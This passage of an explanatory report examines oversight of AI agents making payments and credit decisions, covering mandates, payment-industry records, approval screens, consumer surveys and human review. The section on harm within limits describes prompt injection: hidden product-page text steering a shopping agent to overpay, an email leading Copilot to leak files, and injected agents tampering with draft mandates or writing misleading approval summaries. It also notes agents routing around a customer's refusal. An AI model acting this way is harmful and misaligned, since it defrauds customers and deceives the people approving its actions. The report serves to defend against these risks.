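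|---|---|
| Identity | The institution, responsible person and machine have the necessary confirmations |
| Scope | The act, affected party, date and amount fall within the mandate |
| Policy | The decision complies with the bank's rules |
| Evidence | The required facts have support, and someone has dealt with any gaps |
| Configuration | The model, tools, prompts and rules are the versions in the mandate |
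| Human control | The act may run automatically, has a current approval, or leaves a monitor enough time to stop it |
| Revocation | Nobody has withdrawn the authority |
| Recovery | The bank could cover the loss from this payment as well as those already outstanding |
| Recording | The bank can record the outcome |

If any condition fails, the bank holds the payment. Holding every payment would prevent all invalid ones but would also stop customers from making valid ones, so Kurz and colleagues require a named role to resolve each hold by a deadline.

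An approval covers one act under a particular mandate, policy, system configuration and state of the evidence. If the evidence or the authority changes materially, the bank needs a new approval, because the person agreed based on facts that are no longer true. For example, if a customer approves a transfer to an account paying 4% and the rate drops to 3% before the money is due to leave, the customer has not agreed to make the transfer at 3%. If a supplier replaced the agent's model, the configuration condition would also fail until someone renewed the mandate.

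A limit shared by several payments needs a separate check. Two $40 payments each fit within a $70 limit, but together they exceed it. The bank therefore has to check the limit and reserve the money in one step, so no other payment can use the same allowance in between.

Kurz and colleagues tested the model on 144 constructed sequences of events, such as a withdrawal of authority just before payment. Under their rules, the bank should have blocked 123 of them. A program that relied on the earlier state released 23 of these, while two programs that rechecked the current state made no errors. The results show that a correct assessment can still lead to an unauthorised payment. They don't measure how often this would happen in a real bank, because the researchers wrote both the rules and the cases, and no language model made the decisions.

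The checks cannot correct a mistake in the rules. When the researchers reversed a priority while passing it to the program, the program handled the request differently in 4 of 32 distinct situations, but it followed the wrong rule perfectly every time. This is the translation error from the wealth-management study, and the only way to detect it is to compare the rule in use with the one the bank or customer originally authorised.

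### What the payment industry's records prove

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, is continuing the work. AP2 uses a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for how it may pay. Either mandate can be open, setting conditions such as "these shoes for under $100", or closed, covering one final basket and price.

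A customer who is present approves the closed mandates herself. If she wants the agent to buy in her absence, the process in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and its accompanying guide runs as follows:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates and repeats back what it thinks she wants.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs without a language model, shows her the conditions. She approves them after proving her identity, for example with a fingerprint.
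3. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the task.
4. When the agent finds a match, it signs closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones.
5. The merchant and the payment firms compare the two sets in ordinary, predictable code and refuse the purchase if it breaks a condition.

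AP2's payment conditions can restrict the payees, payment methods, amount, total budget, frequency and dates, which could express most of the household's rules for bills. AP2 has no built-in condition for the $3,000 reserve, which depends on her balance as well as on the payment, although developers can define new conditions. A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, identifies the same gap in a related specification, whose limits cover the transaction but not the circumstances at the time. AP2 also started with "pull" payments such as cards and has left real-time bank transfers for later, so it doesn't yet fit the household's main task of moving savings. Even for shopping, the mandates apply only where both the merchant and the agent's platform support them, according to the documentation for UCP, a commerce protocol that works with AP2.

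Mastercard developed that related specification, called Verifiable Intent, with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity, her instructions and the agent's dealings with the merchant. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, expects the record to help resolve disputes quickly and fairly. The project's own description puts dispute resolution outside the specification's scope, so the record provides evidence, but someone else must decide how to resolve the dispute.

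*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa published a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. According to Mondaq's summary of the rules, a company that provides agent payments must register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records. Complying protects the company from network fines but not from customer claims. Whether a payment under a mandate is legally "authorised" is a separate question.

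The networks' other tools mostly verify identity. Visa offers merchants a Trusted Agent Protocol that helps them tell genuine agents from malicious bots. Mastercard says its Agent Pay supports a cryptographic check of the agent's identity, developed with the internet company Cloudflare. Visa also uses passkeys, which replace passwords, to link each payment to a verified user and an explicit instruction.

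| Record | What it helps to prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 open mandate | Someone approved these limits for this agent | Whether the limits match what the customer wanted |
| AP2 closed mandate signed by the agent | The agent chose this purchase | Whether it was a good purchase |
| Verifiable Intent | The cardholder, her instructions and the purchase belong together | Who should bear a loss |
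| Visa passkey | A verified user gave an instruction | Whether she understood what it allowed |
| Agent identity check (Visa or Mastercard) | The merchant is dealing with a recognised agent | Whether the customer wanted this purchase |

The first row refers to "someone" because AP2 permits an arrangement in which the key that signs for the customer belongs to the agent's provider. The signature then shows that the provider vouched for her consent. This may satisfy a merchant, but it is weaker evidence if the customer and the provider disagree about what she approved.

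### Harm within the limits

A recommendation can satisfy its mandate and still turn out badly. Kurz and colleagues checked how the recommendations in their wealth-management simulation would have performed with the actual exchange rates and bond yields of 2022, while keeping their invented growth scenarios. On average, clients were €77,967 worse off than with a reference service that held cash, and the manager earned €8,816 more. Every recommendation had satisfied its mandate when the system made it, but bond yields then rose further than in the worst scenario.

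Prompt injection can also cause harm without breaking any limits. Lecture slides from UT Austin explain that a model reads its user's request and an attacker's text together, as the same kind of input. The attacker therefore does not need to forge a mandate or steal a key. Planted text changes what the agent proposes, and the agent signs the proposal with its own key, under authority the customer gave it.

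Suppose a customer authorises her agent to buy shoes for under $100 from any seller on a large marketplace. A dishonest seller uses hidden text on a product page to tell the agent that this pair is the only one that meets her needs. The agent pays $99 for shoes that cost $60 elsewhere. The price, merchant and signatures all pass the checks, and the purchase is recorded as properly authorised. Filters that look for planted instructions can help, but determined attackers have repeatedly found ways around them.

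Narrow limits reduce what an attacker can gain. The household's agent can't pay a stranger without approval, so an attacker who controls it can do little more than steer the customer towards a slightly worse account or disrupt her bills. An attacker could do far more in a marketplace, because anyone can become a permitted seller there. Payment limits also don't protect information. The UT Austin slides cite a case in which a single email caused Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to leak files. An agent that reads bank statements could expose them in a similar way without making a payment, so the household's mandate also restricts outgoing messages.

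Attackers can also target the mandate. In AP2, the agent drafts the conditions that the customer later approves. If the agent has already read an attacker's text, it may add a payee or raise a limit in the draft. The trusted surface ensures that the customer sees the conditions she is signing, but she still has to notice the change.

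## Asking the customer to approve each step

The customer can notice an extra payee or a raised limit only if the screen describes it in terms she understands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle computer files. In 31, the approval request showed a technical command but not its effect, so users couldn't make an informed choice. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, which is understandable when the alternative is hundreds of requests in a session.

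### What a request should show

A useful request states exactly what will happen and why, what else the customer could do, and whether she can undo it. For the household's $15,000, it might look like this:

| Part | What the customer sees | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Action | One transfer to savings | The agent has set up a monthly transfer |
| Amount | $15,000, leaving $3,000 | A breach of the reserve |
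| Payee | A new account in her own name, at a named bank | A thief's account |
| Reason | It pays 4%; her current account pays 0.1% | A misread rate |
| Alternatives | 4.3% if she locks the money away for a year; 3.6% elsewhere with easy access | A worse account that pays the supplier commission |
| Undoing it | She can withdraw within one business day, without a fee | A fixed term she did not want |

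The agent shouldn't write the approval screen itself, because an agent that has followed planted instructions could also write a falsely reassuring summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates this kind of attack and attacks that wear the reviewer down with repeated requests. As with the mandate's checks, the amount and payee should come from the bank's records, and the alternatives should come from an independent rate list.

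A yes-or-no button often gives the customer too little control. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to the person, who changes the details before the agent continues. The customer could then raise her reserve to $5,000 instead of rejecting the whole transfer. Her refusals also need to carry over to similar proposals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. If she turns down a one-year deposit, the agent may propose an eleven-month one unless her mandate rules out fixed terms.

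### Why a clear explanation can mislead

The reason given for a step is the part of the approval request most likely to mislead the customer. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the FCA, tested how explanations affect people's ability to spot bad credit decisions. They recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each five credit-card applications. Participants imagined being the applicant and read the applicant's profile, the outcome and an explanation of how an algorithm had helped to decide. They then accepted or challenged the decision, and earned money for correct answers.

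Two of the five decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful rejections:

- The lender's data showed a debt-collection account that the applicant did not have.
- The algorithm looked only at debt collection and ignored an income of £180,000.
- The algorithm failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four types of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it had not used, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had used, with their importance and effect. The third added sources and averages to those factors, and the fourth also gave the exact decision rule. The table shows the share of participants who challenged each wrongful rejection and the share who felt confident about challenging mistakes.

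| | All available data | Factors used | Factors, sources and averages | The same plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Reliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant facts ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

The full list made wrong data slightly harder to find, by about 2 percentage points, perhaps because there was more to read. It helped much more with flawed logic. Adding the decision rule had the clearest effect, since the third and fourth explanations were otherwise identical. It cut the share of people who challenged the reliance on one factor from 71% to 59%. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see an algorithm's reasoning check whether it was followed and forget to ask whether it was sensible.

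The full list does not seem to have made people suspicious of every decision, because all four groups accepted the correct rejection about equally often. But that case was easy, because the applicant had four debt-collection accounts. The researchers did not design the experiment to establish why the explanations worked differently, and they defined a "wrong" decision using a simplified model of who misses payments.

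The household's agent could mislead its customer in a similar way. If the screen shows "Rule: highest rate. Choice: 4.3%", she will probably check that 4.3% is the highest rate and approve. She is more likely to object if the screen also shows a fact that the rule doesn't cover, such as that she would have to wait a year for her money.

Suppliers shouldn't judge a screen by how confident it makes customers feel. In the credit experiment, the explanations that made people more confident led to worse judgements overall. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar result with an agent that operates a computer. When the display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt surer of their answers, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A better test is to plant errors in sample requests and count how many of them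 customers catch.

### Strong customer authentication

In the EU and the UK, the law already requires a form of approval for many electronic payments. Strong customer authentication is meant to establish that the account holder is making the payment. If the customer had a European bank and moved her savings herself, it would work roughly as follows:

1. She enters the payment, and the bank shows her the amount and the payee.
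2. The bank asks for at least two independent proofs of identity. These can be something she knows, such as a password, something she has, such as her phone, or something she is, such as a fingerprint.
3. The bank links the authentication to that amount and payee, so nobody can change either afterwards and reuse it.
4. If the proofs are valid, the bank sends the money.

An agent has no fingerprint, and showing it the amount and payee doesn't make the customer aware of them. It could hold her password and read the codes sent to her phone, but passing both checks would then show only that the agent has access to them. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* asks whether the bank would be authenticating the consumer or the authority she has delegated, and describes three possible ways to comply with the existing rules.

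| Route | What the customer does | Weakness for the household |
|---|---|---|
| Consent at sign-up | Authenticates once and authorises the agent to act from then on | She has not seen later amounts or payees |
| Stored token | Authenticates once, and the agent reuses a digital token based on that | Whoever controls the agent can use the token |
| Trusted payees | Puts chosen payees on a list that needs no further authentication | The list controls who receives money, not how much |

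Solicitors Journal leaves open whether these arrangements would satisfy the rules in substance. Trusted payees suit this household best because the household pays the same five companies every month and saves into an account in the customer's own name. The trusted payee arrangement has no limit on amounts, but the mandate's cap on each bill would make up for that.

The EU is close to replacing its payment law, but most of the new provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029. The Council adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026 (Legal 500, *EU PSD3/PSR*, 2026). The European Parliament's economic committee has also approved the package, and the full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December (The Paypers, *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, 2026).

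Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* reports that the regulation keeps strong customer authentication and clarifies when it applies, including for payments that a merchant initiates. Another change, in the agreed text from the Council of the EU, could matter more to someone with an agent. It says that a bank which suspects fraud should contact the payer and explain the risk before releasing the money. This does not apply to instant euro transfers, which must arrive within ten seconds. If an agent always chose the fastest transfer, its customer would miss this warning, so a slower transfer is worth the wait for a first payment to a new account.

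The EU package will not change UK law. Mills recommended that the FCA "enable the foundations for agentic finance", but left the decision to its board and executives.

### What consumers say they would accept

In April 2026, the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts for the Mills Review. In the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, each person read about three increasingly autonomous versions of one of five financial uses of AI and said how likely they would be to use each. The table shows the share who said they would definitely or probably use each version.

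| | AI recommends | AI asks permission each time | AI acts alone within set goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five uses | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Financially vulnerable people, all uses | 46% | 35% | 28% |

Asking permission therefore makes people more willing to use the AI, but 56% said they would not use it even if it asked each time. Because everyone saw the versions in the same order, some of the decline may come from the contrast with the more cautious version they had just read about.

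People's answers about a hypothetical product are also a poor guide to what they will do. In the same survey, 13% were willing to give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, but only roughly 2% had given one continuing access to their data, accounts or software (14% of the approximately 16% who had used AI for a personal finance task). Part of that gap must be due to the products on offer, and people may change their minds in either direction once they have used one.

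Trust in AI depended heavily on the task. Among people who had used AI, 75% trusted it to explain things clearly, but only 23% trusted it to avoid giving misleading information and 21% to handle personal information responsibly. A customer who trusts AI to be clear but not to avoid misleading them might accept an agent's explanation of a savings account and still want to check the rate.

Many people also misunderstood their legal position. Yonder asked what they could do if they used a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT for investment advice and something went wrong. Only 40% knew they would have no formal route to redress. Another 39% didn't know, and 21% wrongly thought they would have a right to have a complaint considered or could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Among people already using AI for their finances, 41%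 made that mistake.

The people most willing to let an AI act without their approval were often among those who misunderstood the protection. Yonder compared regular AI users who trusted AI to admit ignorance and avoid misleading them with those who did not. In the trusting group, 51% were likely to use an autonomous financial AI and 39% believed they could complain about bad AI advice, compared with 21% and 18% in the other group. A supplier should therefore tell customers about their rights before they choose how often the agent asks for approval, since some may be giving up this check because they believe someone else will compensate them.

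### What happens when people are asked often

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested approvals on 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent as it handled a day of emails, travel and purchases. The tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other 7, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions, went beyond the tasks.

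One group had to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model chooses what to ask | Own standing rules |
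|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Lounge pass approved when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

Even people who saw every action approved 40% of the actions they had not requested. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, because a person can decide that she wants travel insurance after all. The most popular unrequested action was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of this group approved. Without it, the group's approval rate falls to 32%. In the group with standing rules, participants approved 24 of 56 unrequested actions that they had said beforehand the agent should never take, and those approvals are harder to defend.

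The group with standing rules received 40% fewer requests than the group asked to approve every action, but let more through, which suggests that tiredness is not the whole explanation. Yan cannot say why this group let more through. Its members saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about, so the two groups' approval rates are not strictly comparable. The session also took only about 11 minutes, too short for habits to form, and participants were not risking their own money.

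A habit of approving can develop over months of real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 software developers over seven months and 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Submissions did not get smaller, and approval of code written by people fell in the same projects.

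The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. But improvement is less likely to be the full explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. A household would probably start approving requests without reading them closely sooner than these developers, who were practised at finding faults and expected to reject work. After a year of correct electricity bills, the customer has little reason to check the next request carefully.

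Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) decided how carefully to check an AI's work based on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in it. Some described approving actions without thinking about the content. Approving small bills this way is reasonable, provided that requests for large payments look different from requests for small ones.

### Approving everything or only the exceptions

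When the customer approves every step, nobody has to predict which actions will go wrong. The customer might recognise a strange payment that no rule covers. Some banks favour this kind of control, and Bank of America wants a person to approve outgoing money. But a household with five monthly bills and a weekly savings transfer would get more than 100 requests a year, almost all for correct payments.

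If the customer approved only exceptions, the household's mandate would refer perhaps four or five payments a year to her, mainly first payments to new payees. She has more reason to read a request that arrives only every few months. In Yan's experiment, letting the model choose which actions to refer cut the requests from 18 to 10, and only slightly less was blocked than when people had to approve every action. That result makes the approach look more reliable than it is, because the model happened to refer all seven unrequested actions. A separate test used a classifier to sort an agent's tools by their descriptions, and 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped got through. The payee list in the household's mandate does not depend on a model's judgement.

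Standing rules also have to decide whether an action is allowed. Participants in the experiment chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which only postponed that decision. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without interrupting the tasks, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient after the user has approved several. The supplier should propose such a rule and let the customer decide, because repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference, as *Let the Agent Do It?* warns.

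For the household, the exceptions approach looks better, with two additions. The customer could approve a monthly plan that shows the expected bills and the likely transfer to savings, so that she still reviews her finances as a whole. For transfers that she can reverse, the agent could announce what it will do and give her a few hours to cancel. A chance to cancel would be a poor safeguard for a payment to a stranger, because she could not get the money back if she missed the message.

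Customers in vulnerable circumstances may be ill, bereaved or short of money, and frequent approval requests give them more work when they can least manage it. Yonder found that financially vulnerable people were more willing than average to let an AI act alone (28% against 20%), though people with poor financial literacy were not (19%). But a single wrong payment does more harm to someone with little spare cash, so payment caps and delays matter more for these customers.

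Customers also need a way to get help with the approval requests that remain. In the survey, 42% of people said that one of their main reasons for not using AI was that they preferred to discuss money with a human. The new EU rules will require authentication methods that are free, do not depend solely on a smartphone and suit vulnerable users, and an agent's approval requests could meet the same standard. Suppliers should be wary of using age or stated confidence to decide who needs this support. In the credit experiment, 18- to 24-year-olds had the lowest share of correct judgements of any age group, at 77%.

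## Staff review of decisions about credit, advice and debt

Suppose the household's car breaks down for good and the customer applies for a loan to replace it. The lender's agent collects her documents, runs a scoring model and recommends refusing her. Only the lender's staff can check that recommendation before it takes effect. She has some claim to a human check under European law, whereas American law instead requires the lender to tell her why it refused.

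### When the law requires a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender can still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law allows it or if the applicant has explicitly consented. Where the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

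In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an employee pass on the computer's answer. The case concerned the German credit bureau SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Sargeant's *Mind the Gap* reports that in 2025 the same court confirmed that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of an automated decision's logic and result.

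Britain has since loosened its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Lenders may now automate most decisions, and the tighter restrictions remain only for those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A lender that automates a significant decision must tell the applicant, let her respond, involve a person if she asks and let her contest the result. These duties apply only if the decision had "no meaningful human involvement".

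According to Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) in *Unequal Uncertainty*, that wording creates an odd incentive, because a lender may be able to escape the duties by adding a reviewer, even one who barely looks at the file. The applicant could then have fewer rights than someone refused by a computer alone. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", although ministers have the power to do so. For employers, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes the test as whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, is revising its guidance, and its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

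The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to decide each application. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending regulation has postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system in service before that date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, so a lender could keep an old scoring system outside these rules for years.

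In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The Act doesn't require a human reviewer. Sargeant wants Britain to adopt a similar right to reasons, which a lender could not avoid by adding a token reviewer.

| Law | When it applies | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | A person on request, where the lender relies on contract or consent |
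| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Notice, a chance to respond, a person on request and a right to contest |
| AI Act (EU), from 2 December 2027 | AI that assesses creditworthiness | Competent staff who can override or stop the system |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Any refusal of credit | Specific reasons, but no reviewer |

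### What reviewers do at a lender

HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study of German practice by a Berlin research institute, describes a traffic-light system in which a bank's software approves green applications and rejects red ones. Yellow ones go to a risk analyst, who examines the applicant's finances and decides. Front-desk staff can forward unusual cases but have no authority over clear ones. One adviser assumed that his bank could not offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, until a caseworker told him to process their application manually.

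When analysts review only the applications that the system scores as uncertain, they miss its high-confidence errors. For example, if a customer's credit file includes someone else's unpaid debt, the system may reject her application without an analyst ever seeing it.

German banks still mostly use fixed rules rather than adaptive AI, and HIIG found that some staff didn't know which of the two they were working with. This makes it hard for them to judge when the system might be wrong. An AI agent could make that even harder by preparing the file as well as making the recommendation. An analyst who reads only the agent's summary can't tell that it left out a payslip, so she needs the original documents.

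### Automation bias and the reviewer as a detector

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a reviewer to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of dermatologists who became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgment.

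A reviewer is therefore a kind of detector. Reversing a wrong recommendation is a hit, and reversing a sound one is a false alarm. In an invented example, a lender's agent makes 1,000 loan recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewer reverses 40% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the sound ones.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer reverses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation | 30 errors remain | 20 errors corrected | 50 |
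| Sound recommendation | About 902 stay right | About 48 errors created | 950 |

The reviewer's decisions raise the lender's errors from 50 to about 78. She is eight times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a sound one, so she has some ability to tell them apart. But there are 19 sound recommendations for every wrong one, so she introduces more errors than she corrects.

In the earlier notation, with p for the error rate, d for the share of errors caught and f for the share of sound recommendations reversed, review reduces the number of errors only if:

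p × d > (1 − p) × f

With p at 5% and d at 40%, f has to be below about 2.1% for review to reduce the number of errors. The limit is lower for a more accurate agent. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same reviewer would correct 4 errors and introduce about 50. If 200 were wrong, she would correct 80 and introduce 40. Telling her to be more suspicious may not help, because she would probably catch more errors but also reverse more sound recommendations.

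Counting errors gives them all equal weight. The reviewer in the table is worth having if correcting an error does more than about 2.4 times as much good as creating one does harm. That could be true for a lender that reviews only refusals, where correcting a mistaken refusal gives a creditworthy family its mortgage, and wrongly overturning a correct one leaves the bank with a loan that may default. But the lender would have to make that argument openly, and it could not claim that review makes its decisions more accurate.

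### Bankers and investment advice

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested staff review at one of Germany's largest savings banks. They trained a model on about 1.06 million past loans from an online lending platform to predict which borrowers would default. Its predictions were correct for 73% of loans not used in training. In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each looked at ten loans from a set of 24 and advised whether a typical customer should invest in them. They advised first alone, then again after seeing the model's risk rating, and earned money for correct advice.

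The rating moved the bankers closer to the model, but their final advice still differed from the model's in 30% of cases. That advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). With so few bankers, the result is compatible with a true difference between about 8 points worse and 2 points better. The 3-point gap also suggests that when a banker and the model disagreed, the banker was right slightly less than half the time, since only one of them could be right.

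Review therefore did no clear harm to the advice but did not improve it. The bankers had little chance to do better because they had the same seven facts about each loan as the model and spent only about ten minutes on the whole exercise. A loan officer who can phone the applicant has more information to add.

The bankers' involvement had a much clearer effect on customers. Yang and colleagues studied 130 people visiting two branches, each of whom had €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. They told each customer, at random, that the advice came from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker. Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when a banker had worked with the AI than when the AI had advised alone. The effect was concentrated in the riskier loans. Customers followed a banker's advice about as often whether or not they were told that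 an AI had been involved, so they don't seem to have thought that two advisers were better than one. A later online experiment suggested that emotional trust in the adviser was the likelier explanation.

Trusting the advice helped customers in this case because most of it was good. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers who were told a banker was involved ended with payoffs about 45% higher. But mentioning a banker would also make bad advice more persuasive, and they warn against extending the result to unreliable AI. A bank could profit from adding a reviewer who doesn't improve the advice, because customers would follow the AI's recommendations more often.

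### Debt claims that nobody contests

Review worked better in a study of debt collection. When a company sues a borrower in the United States and the borrower doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment, which may lead to deductions from the borrower's wages. In Los Angeles, borrowers respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who check the claim. The court receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in these cases each year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request.

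Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award and 32% needed amendment before judgment. They then built an assistant using GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. For each of seven legal requirements, such as whether the company sued in time, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages it relied on, with links to the original pages.

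The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The comparison covers 204 reviews from each group. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often, averaged across the requirements, and took 25.9% less time. The next table shows how the assistant affected hits and false alarms.

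| Defect (number of cases) | Hits, alone | Hits, with AI | False alarms, alone | False alarms, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out judgment (11) | 73% | 82% | 18% | 9% |
| Reduces the award (18) | 61% | 94% | 7% | 9% |
| Needs an amended claim (44) | 86% | 89% | 31% | 18% |

For two of the three kinds of defect, students caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms, so the assistant did not simply make them more suspicious. The numbers are small, though, and the improvement in hits in the first row comes from a single case.

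Assisted students corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but accepted some in cases that students working alone had judged correctly. The published accuracy rates suggest that about 104 of the assistant's 1,428 recommendations in the compared reviews were wrong, and that about 90 answers were wrong after the students' review. If the students corrected just over half of the 104, they must also have given wrong answers in nearly 40 cases where the assistant was right. Their review improved on the assistant's accuracy by about 1 percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance, so most of the 5.3-point gain over unassisted review came from the assistant.

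In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds that the researchers audited, although 6 had defects that ruled out judgment. The students caught most defects of that kind even without AI. They had a checklist and more than twice as much time as court staff, and they knew they were in a study. Court staff have more experience, but they also do this work every day for months, which a four-hour session can't reproduce. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court.

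### The case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) makes the general case against relying on human review. Green examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot do what most of them require. He also argued that requiring review can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift blame to the reviewer. He would have agencies show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft AI Act, also argued for testing human oversight first and not relying on it if it fails.

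The later experiments support Green's demand for evidence more clearly than his doubts about people's abilities. Bankers given a bare risk rating and no extra information did not improve on the model. Law students who could check each recommendation against the file did much better than students without the assistant, and perhaps slightly better than the assistant alone. Both arrangements would satisfy a policy that requires only "human review".

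Reviewers also differ from one another. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on AI and judges, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time without a significant change in error rates. But it cites another study in which a minority of judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they used information it lacked. If loan officers vary as much, an average for the whole team will hide which officers' reversals help and which do damage.

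### Making review work better

Reviewers who record their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer have less opportunity to anchor on it. Yang and colleagues used this procedure, and also withheld the model's yes-or-no advice so that the bankers would think about the risk rating. Every banker followed the same procedure, so the study can't show whether it helped. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested the idea more directly in a 2021 online experiment with 199 people. Designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer, including one that asked for their own answer first, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least. Judging every case twice also takes time, so a lender might use the procedure only for refusals and large loans.

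Lenders can also direct reviewers to the cases where errors are most likely. Suppose the agent flags 100 of its 1,000 recommendations as uncertain, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. If the reviewer sees only those 100, and corrects and creates errors at the same rates as before, she corrects 12 and creates 3 or 4. The total falls from 50 to about 42, whereas reviewing everything raised it to 78, and she has one-tenth of the work. However, the other 20 errors remain because the agent was confident in those recommendations and did not flag them.

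Sargeant and colleagues measure a prediction's uncertainty by its entropy, where q is the model's estimated probability that the applicant will repay:

H = −q × log₂(q) − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

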